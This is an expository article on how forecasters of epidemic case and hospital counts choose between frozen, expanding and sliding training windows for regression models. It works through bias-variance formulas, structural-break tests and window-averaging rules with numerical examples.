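# Sliding windows and full history in regression forecasts of epidemics

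## Three ways to train a forecasting regression on an epidemic series

A regression forecast of an epidemic predicts future cases, hospital admissions or deaths from recent values of the same series, sometimes with extra inputs such as test results or the weather. It multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the products. The forecaster estimates the coefficients from past data and has to decide how much of the past to use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some teams trained on the latest three weeks and others on every day they had. Training on a short record makes the estimates noisier because it averages out less of the random variation in daily counts, but it leaves out data from before a new variant or a lockdown changed conditions.

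### One training row

Take a daily count of new cases, y, and suppose the forecaster wants the count seven days ahead. A simple autoregression, meaning a regression of a series on its own past, is

log y(t+7) = a + b₁ log y(t) + b₂ log y(t−7) + error

The forecaster makes the forecast on day t, the forecast origin, using only the data available by then. The horizon is seven days. The logarithm suits epidemics because infections multiply. On a log scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate, the daily change in the natural logarithm of cases. A growth rate of 0.03 means about 3% more cases each day.

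A training row is one past instance of this equation in which every count is known. Say a region reported 400 cases on 17 November 2021, 500 on 24 November and 640 on 1 December. The row for 1 December has log 640 (6.46) as its target, and log 500 (6.21) and log 400 (5.99) as its inputs. The row for 30 November pairs that day's count with those of 23 and 16 November, and so on back to the start of the series.

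For a forecaster on 1 December, "training on the last 28 days" means finding the a, b₁ and b₂ that minimise the squared errors over the 28 rows whose targets run from 4 November to 1 December. The oldest row contains the count from 21 October, so the 28 rows need 42 days of data. An author who writes "28 days" may mean the number of rows or the number of days of data.

The forecaster then puts the counts of 1 December and 24 November into the fitted equation to get a forecast for 8 December. With a = 0, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = −1, the equation repeats last week's growth factor of 1.28 and gives 819 cases. With a = 0, b₁ = 1.5 and b₂ = −0.5, half of last week's growth (on the log scale) carries over, and the forecast is 724. With a = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, the forecast is 640, the same as the 1 December count. The coefficients describe how far a rise tends to continue, which a restriction or a new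 variant can change.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used almost this equation for the United States. They predicted case rates 7 to 21 days ahead from the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. Their training data covered only 21 days, but they pooled 306 hospital referral regions (groups of counties that share hospitals), which gave 306 × 21 = 6,426 rows to estimate four coefficients. Case rates in neighbouring regions and on consecutive days are correlated, so those rows contain considerably less information than 6,426 independent ones would.

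### Frozen, expanding and sliding

The training window is the past data from which the forecaster estimates the coefficients. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, distinguished three ways of setting it as time passes. With a frozen model (called "fixed" in econometrics), the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, from an early period, and keeps them. An expanding window ("recursive") starts at the first observation and grows with every forecast. A sliding window ("rolling") keeps a constant width by dropping its oldest row whenever it adds a new one.

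Suppose the series begins on 1 January 2021, so that the first complete row has 15 January as its target. The dates of the training targets at three forecast origins are then:

| Forecast origin | Frozen model | Expanding window | Sliding window, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2021 | 15 January to 1 July (168 rows) | 15 January to 1 July (168 rows) | 4 June to 1 July |
| 1 October 2021 | 15 January to 1 July (168 rows) | 15 January to 1 October (260 rows) | 4 September to 1 October |
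| 1 December 2021 | 15 January to 1 July (168 rows) | 15 January to 1 December (321 rows) | 4 November to 1 December |

The estimator is the same throughout. With x the inputs of a row (including a 1 for the constant) and z its target, least squares gives

b = (Σ x x′)⁻¹ Σ x z

and the schemes differ only in which rows enter the two sums. The frozen model does not ignore new data altogether. On 1 December it still takes the counts of 1 December and 24 November as inputs, and only its coefficients date from July.

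According to *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, the expanding window uses more observations, while the sliding window is robust to breaks, though its width is an arbitrary choice. The frozen model's main strength is that the analyst estimates it only once, but this saves little time with a linear regression, which a laptop refits in a fraction of a second.

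### Constant coefficients, and what ends them

Non-adaptive regression assumes that the coefficients never change, and under that assumption the case for using the full history is strong. If the same a, b₁ and b₂ held in February and in November, and the rows are equally noisy, a February row is as good a guide to the coefficients as a November row, and dropping it throws information away. A count of five is much noisier on the log scale than a count of 5,000, but that is a reason to give the row less weight, not to discard it. The gain from extra data can be large. When the regression is just a straight line through log counts, the variance of the estimated growth rate (the part of its error that comes from random noise) falls with roughly the cube of the number of days, so doubling the window cuts the variance to about an eighth, by the derivation in *Combining digital data streams and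 epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025). Clark and McCracken (2004) give the general result in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, writing that without a break, "the recursive scheme is always best".

Forecasters choose a window based on the length of the series as well as on theory. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially when the series is short. Clark and McCracken noticed that finance researchers tend to slide the window while macroeconomists tend to expand it, and suspected that this is because financial series are longer. With a new pathogen, the short series favors an expanding window, but the changing conditions behind it favor a sliding one.

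A lasting change in how the series behaves is a regime change. Econometricians call it a structural break when it shifts a regression's coefficients at one date. Epidemics supply several kinds:

- A more transmissible variant makes cases grow faster from the same starting count.
- A restriction, or its end, changes how long a rise continues.
- Vaccination lowers the number of hospital patients that follow from a given number of infections.
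- A new testing rule changes the reported count even if infections stay the same.

Rows from before such a change pull the estimate towards coefficients that no longer apply. This bias, unlike variance, does not shrink as more old rows are added. Clark and McCracken describe the choice of window as a balance between bias and variance. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), a window chosen by a selection rule did about as well as the full sample when the coefficients were stable and better when they were not. An Ontario case study, *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), found that more history did not always help when older periods differed from recent ones in surveillance and transmission.

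### Other things called a window

The look-back window is the set of recent values that a model takes as inputs for one forecast. It is easy to confuse with the training window, which can have a very different length. In the model of McDonald and colleagues, the look-back window spans 15 days, from today's rate to the rate 14 days ago, and the training window spans 21 days. A longer look-back window adds coefficients to estimate, while a longer training window adds rows of data to estimate them from. The evaluation period is the span of dates over which researchers score the forecasts, which for McDonald and colleagues was 9 June to 31 December 2020.

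These terms vary between papers. In *CoviHawkes* (2021), a forecasting model for India, the "forecasting window" is the 7, 14 or 28 days being predicted, and the model trains on all data before then. The 90-day "calibration period" in *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* is a training window. A "28-day window" in an abstract could therefore be the training period or the forecast period, and readers should check which before comparing it with other windows.

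The term "adaptive" is used just as loosely. In *The benefit of augmenting open data with clinical data-warehouse EHR*, Ferté, Jouhet and colleagues (2022) forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in Bordeaux University Hospital 7 and 14 days ahead. Their best model was a linear regression with an elastic-net penalty, which shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful inputs, often to zero. They refitted it every day from 1 December 2020 to 17 January 2022 and called this adaptive, partly because the penalty could select different inputs each day. But each day's training set was an expanding window of all the data since 16 May 2020, so the coefficients could change only as fast as new rows outweighed old ones. By 1 September 2021, data from July and August 2021 made up about 13% of the training set.

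From June to December 2020, positive tests rose and fell ahead of hospital numbers, which made them a good predictor. In late summer 2021, positive tests climbed steeply but hospital numbers did not climb similarly, probably because of vaccination. Ferté and colleagues' model forecast too many patients that summer, and again in the winter of 2021–22 as Omicron spread. They acknowledged that it did not adjust to such changes immediately. Its median error was still modest, at 13.6% for 7-day forecasts and 19.8% for 14-day forecasts. How much a sliding window would have helped is unknown, because they published comparisons only of data sources, smoothing spans and types of model.

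Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, slid the window, citing "new safety regulations, vaccines, or virus variants" as a reason. This is adaptive regression in the stricter sense, because old rows leave the training data and the coefficients are free to change. They forecast Germany's hospitalisation rate a week ahead between June 2022 and the end of 2023, moving forward seven days at a time through 68 test weeks. They call the training window the "context window", and its width depended on the model. They gave linear regression seven days because they feared that a line through 70 days would smooth away the recent trend. Its main input was the day number, so in its basic form it had a training window but no look-back window. They gave 70 days to ARIMA, a classical model that combines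 past values with past forecast errors, and to two methods built from decision trees. ARIMA missed by 4.76% on average and linear regression by 8.47%, but model and window changed together, so the gap is not evidence about window width.

### Replaying the past without future data

Researchers compare training schemes by testing them on past data. They choose a forecast origin, fit the model to the data before it, make a forecast and score it, then move the origin forward by a fixed step and repeat. The rule in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) is to score forecasts only on observations not used to fit the model. Many origins are better than one, because a single origin may fall in a quiet month.

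Cutting the series at the forecast date doesn't keep out all later information, because health agencies revise their counts for weeks. The figure for 1 October that a researcher downloads today may not be the figure anyone saw in October. McDonald and colleagues trained on "vintage" data, the numbers as they stood on each forecast date. The COVIDcast data service, described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, has an "as of" feature for retrieving them. When McDonald and colleagues reran everything on finalised data, scores were up to 10% better than a real forecaster could have achieved, and the ranking of the models changed. Ferté and colleagues had no old versions of their data, but dated each input by when it became available, which was one day late for the hospital's own records and five days late for test results from the surrounding department.

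Smoothing can leak future data too. The German wastewater programme draws its published curve with a symmetric smoother, which uses later measurements to estimate earlier values, so Radermacher and colleagues replaced it with a one-sided version that looks back four weeks. They assumed that the data were complete up to each forecast origin, which makes every model in the comparison look more accurate than it would have been in real time. Choosing a window width because it did best over the evaluation period is another leak, since no forecaster could have known at the time which width would do best.

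### Measures of error

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and outcome, in cases or patients. Large places and epidemic peaks dominate it, so a model can do badly in every small region and still have a low MAE. The abbreviation can also mean median absolute error, as in the Bordeaux study, where the best model's was 6.67 patients at seven days. A few weeks with very large errors barely change a median.

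Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the observed value, so errors can be compared between large and small places. It also makes small errors look large when counts are low. Radermacher and colleagues point out that a forecast of 1 against an outcome of 2 is a 50% error. MAPE favours low forecasts because the error from underestimating a count cannot exceed 100%, while the error from overestimating it has no limit.

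Researchers can also take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before subtracting. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that the result equals the horizon times the error in the average growth rate. Suppose the outcome two weeks ahead is 1,000 cases. A forecaster whose growth rate is 0.02 a day too high predicts 1,323, and one whose rate is 0.02 too low predicts 756. The absolute errors are 323 and 244, but on the log scale both errors are 0.28. The log scale ignores absolute size, so missing 10 patients out of 20 counts the same as missing 1,000 out of 2,000, though a hospital manager would care more about the second. Zeros have no logarithm, so researchers usually add 1 to every count. In forecasts for European countries, Bosse and colleagues found that errors in raw counts penalize a model most for overshooting a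 peak, while log errors penalize missing the start of a wave more heavily than raw errors do. The choice of scale can therefore change which training window scores best.

The common measure for forecasts that state a range is the weighted interval score (WIS), which is explained in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021). An interval's score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance missed. An interval from 500 to 900 scores 400 if the outcome is 700, and 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400 if the outcome is 1,000. WIS is a weighted average of several such scores and the absolute error of the median forecast, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error. Bracher and colleagues recommend reporting the width and the penalties separately,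 because a single WIS value can't be used to tell whether a model was vague or overconfident. WIS values are not always comparable between papers, since McDonald and colleagues add up the terms that Bracher and colleagues average.

All these averages depend on which months they cover. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 73 successive weeks and found that they performed worst when cases were changing fast, and worst of all in the early Omicron wave. In the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasters' 95% intervals. A long training window, which gives steadier forecasts, will score better over mostly calm months, while a method that responds quickly will score better over a period with many turning points.

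## A worked example: forecasting after the growth rate jumps

A model with one coefficient is enough to show the advantages and disadvantages of a short training window. If we fix b₁ at 1 and b₂ at 0 in the previous section's autoregression, the forecast for next week is today's log count plus the constant a, which represents seven days of growth. The forecaster then only has to estimate the growth rate. The simplest estimate is the average daily change in log cases over the last w days.

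Assume that each daily change is the true growth rate plus noise, which has variance σ² and is independent from day to day. The growth rate jumped by δ, n days before the forecast origin, and stays at its new value until the target date. Econometricians call such a series a random walk with drift, where the drift is the growth rate. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derived the error of one-step-ahead forecasts for such a series, with financial markets in mind.

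### Noise and stale days

If w is no larger than n, every change in the average dates from after the jump. The estimate is then right on average, and its only error is leftover noise, with variance σ²/w. If w is larger than n, the average also contains w − n stale days, each of them off by δ, so the estimate would miss by δ(w − n)/w even without noise. For w ≥ n, the mean squared error of the estimated growth rate is

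σ²/w + δ²((w − n)/w)²

The first term is the variance, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the squared bias, which is zero at w = n and rises towards δ² as the window grows, because the share of stale days, (w − n)/w, approaches 1.

A forecast h days ahead multiplies the estimated growth rate by h, and so multiplies its squared error by h². Cases also pick up h new days of noise between the forecast origin and the target date, which add hσ². The mean squared error of the log forecast is therefore

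hσ² + h²[σ²/w + δ²((w − n)/w)²]

The choice of window does not affect hσ². Setting h = 1 and dividing the whole expression by σ² gives Pesaran and Pick's formula. A bad growth estimate matters more at longer horizons, because doubling h doubles hσ² and quadruples the other terms. The best window stays the same, because h² multiplies both the variance and the bias.

### One week after the jump

This example uses σ = 0.10, so the daily change in cases is typically about 10 percentage points above or below the trend. The growth rate is −0.03 for 200 days and then jumps to +0.07, so δ = 0.10. A week later (n = 7), the region reports 1,000 cases, and the forecaster predicts the count seven days ahead (h = 7). At the true growth rate, cases would reach 1,632.

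| Training window | Average growth estimate | Forecast at that growth rate | Mean squared error | Mean squared error had there been no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | +0.070 | 1,632 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 14 days | +0.020 | 1,150 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 28 days | −0.005 | 966 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Full history (207 days) | −0.027 | 830 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

In the 14-day row, noise in the average contributes 49 × 0.01/14 = 0.035. Half the days in the window come from before the jump, so bias contributes 49 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.1225. The unavoidable error of 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 brings the total to 0.2275.

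The square root of the error for the seven-day window is 0.37 on the log scale, so the forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.45. For the full history it is 0.73, a factor of about 2.1. The full-history fit also forecasts falling cases a week into a rise.

The last column shows that if the growth rate had never changed, the seven-day window would have an error of 0.14, twice that of the full history. The short window would have this disadvantage on every forecast date in a calm period. If a forecaster had to choose between the two without knowing whether this jump had happened a week ago, the full history would have the lower expected error as long as the chance of the jump was below about 15%.

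That calculation favors the full history, because its forecast error lasts for months after a jump. Thirty days after the jump the error is still 0.44, while the seven-day window's has been back at 0.14 for more than three weeks. The seven-day window does worse only on the day of the jump (0.63 against 0.56), when neither window contains any of the new growth and the shorter one is noisier.

### How long each window takes to catch up

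With an expanding window that holds m days from before the jump and n from after it, the estimated growth rate has moved a fraction n/(m + n) of the way to the new rate. It is halfway when n = m, so the window needs as many days after the jump as it had before. With a sliding window of w days, the estimate has moved n/w of the way. It is halfway after w/2 days and reaches the new rate after w days, when all the old data have left the window.

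In the example, the estimate takes 200 days to move halfway from the old growth rate to the new one with the expanding window, and 14 days with a 28-day sliding window. It turns positive after 3 days with a 7-day window, 9 days with the 28-day window, and 86 days with the expanding window. At a growth rate of 0.07, cases would multiply about 400-fold in 86 days, so any real wave would be over before the average expanding-window forecast showed a rise. The expanding window's delay also grows with the length of the record. After 400 days of decline instead of 200, its estimate would take 172 days to turn positive.

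Few epidemics shrink for 200 days in a row, though, and earlier waves change the result. Pesaran and Pick show that the biases from several jumps add up, so a past rise and a past fall can cancel. Suppose the 200 days consisted of 60 days of growth at 0.07 and 140 days of decline at −0.03, which returns cases to where they started. The average growth rate over the full history is then close to zero, and the forecast is close to "no change". The mean squared error of this full-history forecast is 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the 14-day window and 0.36 for the 28-day window. The 28-day window does worst because it contains many days of the latest decline and none of the earlier growth that would offset them.

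### The best width after a jump

To find the width with the smallest error, write u = 1/w. The error of the growth estimate becomes σ²u + δ²(1 − nu)², a parabola in u, and setting its slope to zero gives 1 − nu = σ²/(2nδ²). In terms of the width,

w* = n/(1 − σ²/(2nδ²))

The subtracted fraction σ²/(2nδ²) is the share of the window that should be stale days. It is never zero, so in principle some data from before the jump always help, but a forecaster can only add whole days. Adding the first stale day lowers the error whenever the jump is no bigger than the daily noise (δ ≤ σ).

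In the example, w* = 7/(1 − 1/14) ≈ 7.5. An eight-day window has an error of 0.139 and a seven-day window 0.140, so including one day from before the jump barely helps. Older data help more when the jump is smaller. If the growth rate goes from −0.01 to +0.01, then δ = 0.02 and σ²/(2δ²) = 12.5. While n is at or below 12.5, the formula has no solution and every extra day of history lowers the error, so the full history is best for the first 12 days. On day 14 the best width is 131 days, which cuts the error of the growth estimate by about 45% compared with using only the 14 new days. The best width falls to 50 days on day 25, then rises as new data accumulate.

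After a jump of δ in the growth rate, the best window width is never less than 2σ²/δ², which is 50 days for δ = 0.02, 8 days for δ = 0.05 and 2 days for δ = 0.10. A 28-day sliding window is therefore too short for changes of around 0.02 a day, and too long in the weeks after a change of 0.10. No single width suits both, and the best width changes from day to day. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, a study that tested its methods on US stock returns, reaches the same conclusion for regressions in general. According to its abstract, the best width depends on the size of the break, the time since it, and how closely the predictions follow the outcomes.

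The formula also needs n and δ, which a forecaster rarely knows; the next section covers the rules that do without them.

### A growth rate that drifts

Growth rates also change gradually, as people become more cautious or immunity builds up. Suppose the growth rate takes a small random step every day, with standard deviation q. The value j days ago then differs from today's by j steps, with variance jq². Averaging over a window of w days gives a squared error from staleness of about q²w/3, so the total error of the growth estimate is

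σ²/w + q²w/3

One term falls with w and the other rises, and the sum is smallest at

w* ≈ √3·σ/q

With σ = 0.10 and q = 0.01, the best width is about 17 days. A q of 0.01 means that the growth rate changes quickly, typically by 0.026 in a week and 0.055 in a month. If q were 0.002, the best width would be 87 days. The growth rate also keeps drifting during the forecast horizon, which adds the same amount to the forecast error for every window.

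A slightly wrong width adds little error here. Any window from 10 to 28 days has an error within about 16% of the best, while a 200-day window has six times the error. *Near-optimal Moving Average Estimation at Characteristic Timescales* (Haeri, Beal and Jerath, 2020) reports the same tolerance in simulations that averaged noisy measurements of a randomly drifting signal. The method used to pick the window tends to give longer windows than the ideal, but the mean squared error was only 2.5% above the lowest that any window achieved. When the signal swung up and down regularly, the excess error grew with the speed of the swings and reached 33%.

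If the growth rate instead falls steadily by c a day, its average over w days lags by about cw/2, and the best width is the cube root of 2σ²/c². That is again about 17 days for a growth rate that goes from +0.07 to −0.03 over 50 days, roughly as it does around the peak of a wave. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, proved more generally that if the coefficients of a regression follow any smooth curve over T observations, the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3). The exponent comes from the same balance between a variance of σ²/w and a squared lag that grows with w². They point out that the result doesn't determine which width a forecaster should use, because the constant in front of T^(2/3) is unknown.

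### Pesaran and Timmermann on data from before a break

Keeping some data from before a structural break can reduce the forecast error, although the usual advice is to discard it all. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed this in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* for regressions with any number of inputs. The older data make the estimated coefficients steadier, which can outweigh the bias they add if the break is not too large. In their analysis, the best share of pre-break data is higher when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the noise increased at the break. If the noise variance stays the same, their formula for a simple average is the σ²/(2nδ²) derived above.

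The noise condition matters for epidemics because new waves often start from low counts, which are noisier on the log scale, so the noise tends to shrink as the wave builds. Old days are then less useful than the formula suggests. If an old day's noise variance is more than about twice that of the new days, adding it to a plain average makes the estimate worse, even if the growth rate never changed.

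More coefficients favor a longer window. In Pesaran and Timmermann's formula, the variance term grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, and so does the best share of old data. Two weeks after a break that shifts the forecast by one standard deviation of the noise, the formula gives a window of about 14.5 days for a model with one coefficient and about 22 days for a model with ten. They also recommend that any window contain at least two or three times as many observations as there are coefficients, which would rule out a 14-day window for a ten-input model of a single region.

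Their simulations suggest that the result is hard to exploit in practice. In one of them, a series with 100 observations depended on its own previous value, and that coefficient dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 after observation 75. A forecaster who knew the date of the break and used only the 25 later observations had a mean squared error 57% as large as with the full history. Adding the theoretically best share of older data raised this to 59%, because the forecaster had to estimate the size of the break from the same 25 observations. In another simulation, the coefficients stayed constant but the noise became four times larger after observation 75, and using only the last 25 observations was 17% worse than using everything. So the theorem is a reason not to drop old data automatically, but the gain from keeping some may be small after a large break whose date is known.

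### What changes in an autoregression

The 2006 theory assumes that the inputs are unrelated to the noise, past or future. This assumption fails in an autoregression because today's noise is part of today's count, which is an input to later forecasts. Least squares therefore underestimates how persistent the series is, even without a break, and the underestimate is worse with fewer rows.

In *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2003) simulated a series in which each value was 0.9 times the previous one plus a constant and noise. Their estimates of the 0.9 coefficient averaged 0.53 from ten rows, 0.82 from fifty and 0.86 from a hundred. If the estimate is too low, the forecast returns to the average too fast, so it predicts too few cases when cases are above average, which is when hospitals most need the forecast.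 The worked example leaves out this short-window bias because its only coefficient is an average.

Including pre-break rows can reduce this bias. If persistence fell at the break, those rows raise the estimate while the small sample lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. With a drop from 0.9 to 0.6, the average estimate was closest to the truth when the fit included three pre-break rows, even with a hundred rows available after the break. After a rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the pre-break rows also lower the estimate, but with only 10 to 20 post-break rows, including up to 30 pre-break rows still reduced the bias.

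Their finding on jumps in the average level is the most favourable to full history. When the mean of the series went from 1 to 2 or back, the longer pre-break windows had the lowest forecast errors, and they concluded that an expanding window is hard to beat after such a break. The size of the break explains much of this. With a coefficient of 0.9, moving the mean from 1 to 2 moves the regression's constant only from 0.1 to 0.2, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 1 in the formula for the best width, the full history stays best for the first 50 observations after the jump. In the epidemic example the jump is as large as the noise rather than a tenth of it, so the finding doesn't carry over.

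Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, extended the simulations to pairs of series with a long-run link between them. In one experiment, the link weakened ten observations before the forecast. The forecast error rose as Nocciola added the first five older observations, fell below its starting value after about twenty, and was lowest with a hundred, the most in the experiment. The one-coefficient formula never produces an error that rises and then falls as older observations are added. With several coefficients, a forecaster who adds a few days of history and sees worse forecasts cannot conclude that a much longer history would be even worse. When there were a hundred observations after the break, the error was lowest with three older ones.

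### Correlated noise and weekly reporting

The variance term σ²/w holds only if the noise is independent from day to day. *Spectral analysis and Allan variance calculation in the case of phase noise* (2012), a paper on clock and oscillator stability, covers the general case, in which averaging more correlated data points may not reduce the variance as the formula predicts. In an epidemic, a holiday or a large outbreak can push growth up for several days in a row. If the correlation between one day's noise and the next is 0.5 and fades geometrically, the variance of a long average is about three times σ²/w, and 28 days carry about as much information as 9 independent ones. The best width for a drifting growth rate then rises from 17 days to about 30.

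Reporting errors do the opposite. If a laboratory reports 200 of Tuesday's cases on Wednesday, Tuesday's change is too low and Wednesday's too high, and the two cancel in the average. In fact the average of w daily changes depends on only two numbers, because all the counts in between cancel:

(log y(t) − log y(t−w))/w

An error in today's count therefore makes both the estimated growth rate and the starting point of the forecast wrong. Fitting a straight line through all the log counts uses every day, and it gives a better estimate when the noise is mostly in the reporting. The previous section's result that the variance falls with the cube of the window length applies in that case, so longer windows help considerably more than the worked example implies.

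Weekly cycles cause a larger problem. Suppose a region reports 40% fewer cases on Sundays than on weekdays. On a Wednesday, a ten-day window compares that day's count with a Sunday's, and the difference in reporting alone adds 0.05 to the estimated daily growth rate, which makes a seven-day forecast 43% too high. With the eight-day window, the best whole number of days in the worked example, a forecast made on a Monday is 56% too high because the window compares Monday's count with a Sunday's. Windows of 7, 14 or 28 days avoid this error because they compare the same weekday, so for daily counts it makes sense to round the best width to a multiple of seven. Replacing each count with its seven-day average also removes the cycle, but it makes neighbouring days strongly correlated, and the average describes conditions about three days ago.

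### When recent growth is an input

In the worked example, the growth rate is the coefficient, so new growth can affect the forecast only through the training window. In the previous section's autoregression, it can also do so through the look-back window. With a = 0, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = −1, the autoregression repeats last week's growth, exactly as the seven-day window does, whatever data the forecaster used to estimate those coefficients. A week after the jump, a full-history autoregression with these values would also have an error of 0.14.

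Whether least squares finds such coefficients depends on the history. In 200 days of steady decline, last week's deviation from the trend is noise and doesn't help predict next week's. The fit therefore puts b₁ near 1, b₂ near 0 and a near −0.21, and the forecast is again close to the full-history one, which had an error of 0.53. If the history includes several earlier waves, the regression can learn that a week of growth tends to precede another. An old wave can therefore be useful training data for a model that has growth among its inputs, even though the wave's own growth rate no longer applies.

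## Rules for choosing the window when the date of the change is unknown

Most of the practical rules for choosing a window come from econometrics. Some estimate the date and size of the change, while others do without those estimates. Both kinds can be tested on the worked example, in which the growth rate is −0.03 for 200 days and then jumps to +0.07, and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 0.10.

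### Finding the break and training on later data

One rule is to find the latest break and drop everything before it. The forecaster splits the history at every possible date, fits the regression separately on each side, and keeps the split that reduces the squared errors most. The forecaster then tests whether the reduction is larger than noise alone would produce. The largest of many reductions is often big by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold than for a date fixed in advance. For one coefficient at the 5% level, the threshold is 8.85 instead of 3.84.

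In the worked example, with m days before the jump and n days after it, the test statistic is roughly

δ²/(σ²(1/n + 1/m))

plus noise. It reaches 3.84 about 4 days after the jump and 8.85 after about 9 days, when cases have nearly doubled. If the growth rate had jumped by only 0.05, reaching 8.85 would take 43 days. For a jump of 0.02 the statistic never gets there, because with 200 earlier days it cannot exceed 8.

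The real delay is longer because the 8.85 threshold applies to a search that skips the first and last 15% of the series, where one side of the split has too few rows. The true date of the jump enters the searched range only after 36 days, when cases have risen twelvefold. Until then, the test can detect a break, but the date it gives will be too early. Searching closer to the end of the series requires a higher threshold.

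Pesaran and Timmermann found the same tendency in simulations with 100 observations. When a large break came after observation 75, the estimated date averaged 62, so the "post-break" sample included about 13 observations from before the break. Even with a correct date, a week of post-break data from one region is too little to estimate a regression with several coefficients.

### Breaks that are too small to act on

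Modelling a real break isn't always worthwhile, because dropping the older data makes the forecast noisier. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, worked out how large a break must be before a forecast from the later data beats one from the full sample. If the date is known, the statistic above must exceed 1, apart from noise, which means the break must be larger than one standard deviation of its own estimate. In the worked example, a jump of 0.10 passes by the second day, while a jump of 0.02 takes 29 days.

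If the date is unknown, the break has to be larger to justify dropping the older data. It may need to be as large as three standard deviations when it came early in the sample, because the estimated date then tends to be too late and good data are discarded. The required size falls for later breaks, whose estimated dates tend to be too early, so the window keeps a few older observations that make the estimate more stable.

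Boot and Pick turned this into a test that rejects only when the break is probably large enough to matter. They applied it to 130 monthly US economic series, with training windows of 120 months. For a regression on the previous month's value, the standard test flagged a break in 22% of the windows and theirs in 10%. With six earlier months as inputs, the shares were 11% and 4%. In windows where at least one test found a break, forecasts that followed the new test had a mean squared error about 5% lower than forecasts that followed the standard test in the one-month model, and 7% lower in the six-month model. This shows that the standard test flags breaks too often, but not how much either test improves on never looking for breaks.

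They also studied a weighted average of the two forecasts that gives the full-sample one a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the test statistic. A week after the jump in the worked example, ζ is about 6.8, so the full history gets a weight of 13%. The combined forecast is about 1,500 cases, compared with 1,632 at the true growth rate. In their simulations, the combined forecast beat the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates, but it did worse than the full-sample forecast when the break was small and its date uncertain.

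### Scoring candidate widths on recent forecasts

Cross-validation can choose a window without a known break date. The forecaster lists candidate widths and computes the forecasts that each would have produced at the time over a recent evaluation period. The forecaster then uses the width with the lowest average error for the next forecast. Renewal models of epidemics use a related method, accumulated prediction error.

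The forecaster must also choose the length of the evaluation period. If it is short, the ranking of candidate windows depends heavily on chance, and if it is long, the ranking may reflect conditions that have ended. Pesaran and Timmermann scored forecasts on the last 25 of 100 observations and required at least ten more for the first fit. With these settings, the shortest candidate window was 36 observations long. When the break came after observation 75, every candidate included data from before the break, so the rule could not choose the right window.

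A one-week forecast horizon adds a further delay, because the latest forecast anyone can score today was made seven days ago. A week after the jump in the worked example, every scored forecast comes from a model fitted only to data from before the jump. Short windows will probably look worse than long ones at that point, because they are noisier and their advantage appears only once the models are fitted to data from after the jump. One-day-ahead forecasts can be scored sooner, but their errors are mostly daily noise.

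### Averaging over windows

A forecaster can fit the same regression on many windows and average the forecasts, which requires choosing only a minimum width. Pesaran and Timmermann compared this method with the other rules on 5,000 simulated series for each kind of break. Each value in a series depends on the previous value and one other input. The table gives the mean squared error as a multiple of the full-history error, for a break after observation 75 of 100.

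| What changed | Later data only, true date | Later data only, estimated date | Cross-validation | Equal average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Own coefficient, 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Input's coefficient, 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Input's coefficient, 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Noise, 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

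Estimating the date worked best when the change was large and therefore easy to date. Averaging was better for the smaller change in the input's coefficient, and it avoided most of the loss of accuracy when only the noise changed. All three practical rules increased the error by 2 to 3% when nothing had changed. That increase is small compared with the benefit when the input's coefficient went from 1 to 2, where the full history's error was 1.8 to 2.5 times as large as theirs. Cross-validation did better when the break came in the middle of the sample, where it did about as well as estimating the date (0.62 against 0.63 for the change from 0.9 to 0.7).

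Weighting the windows by their recent accuracy did worse than equal weights after the late break, at 0.88 against 0.73 for the change from 0.9 to 0.7. This is probably because it could include only windows long enough to score, while the equal average included windows as short as ten observations.

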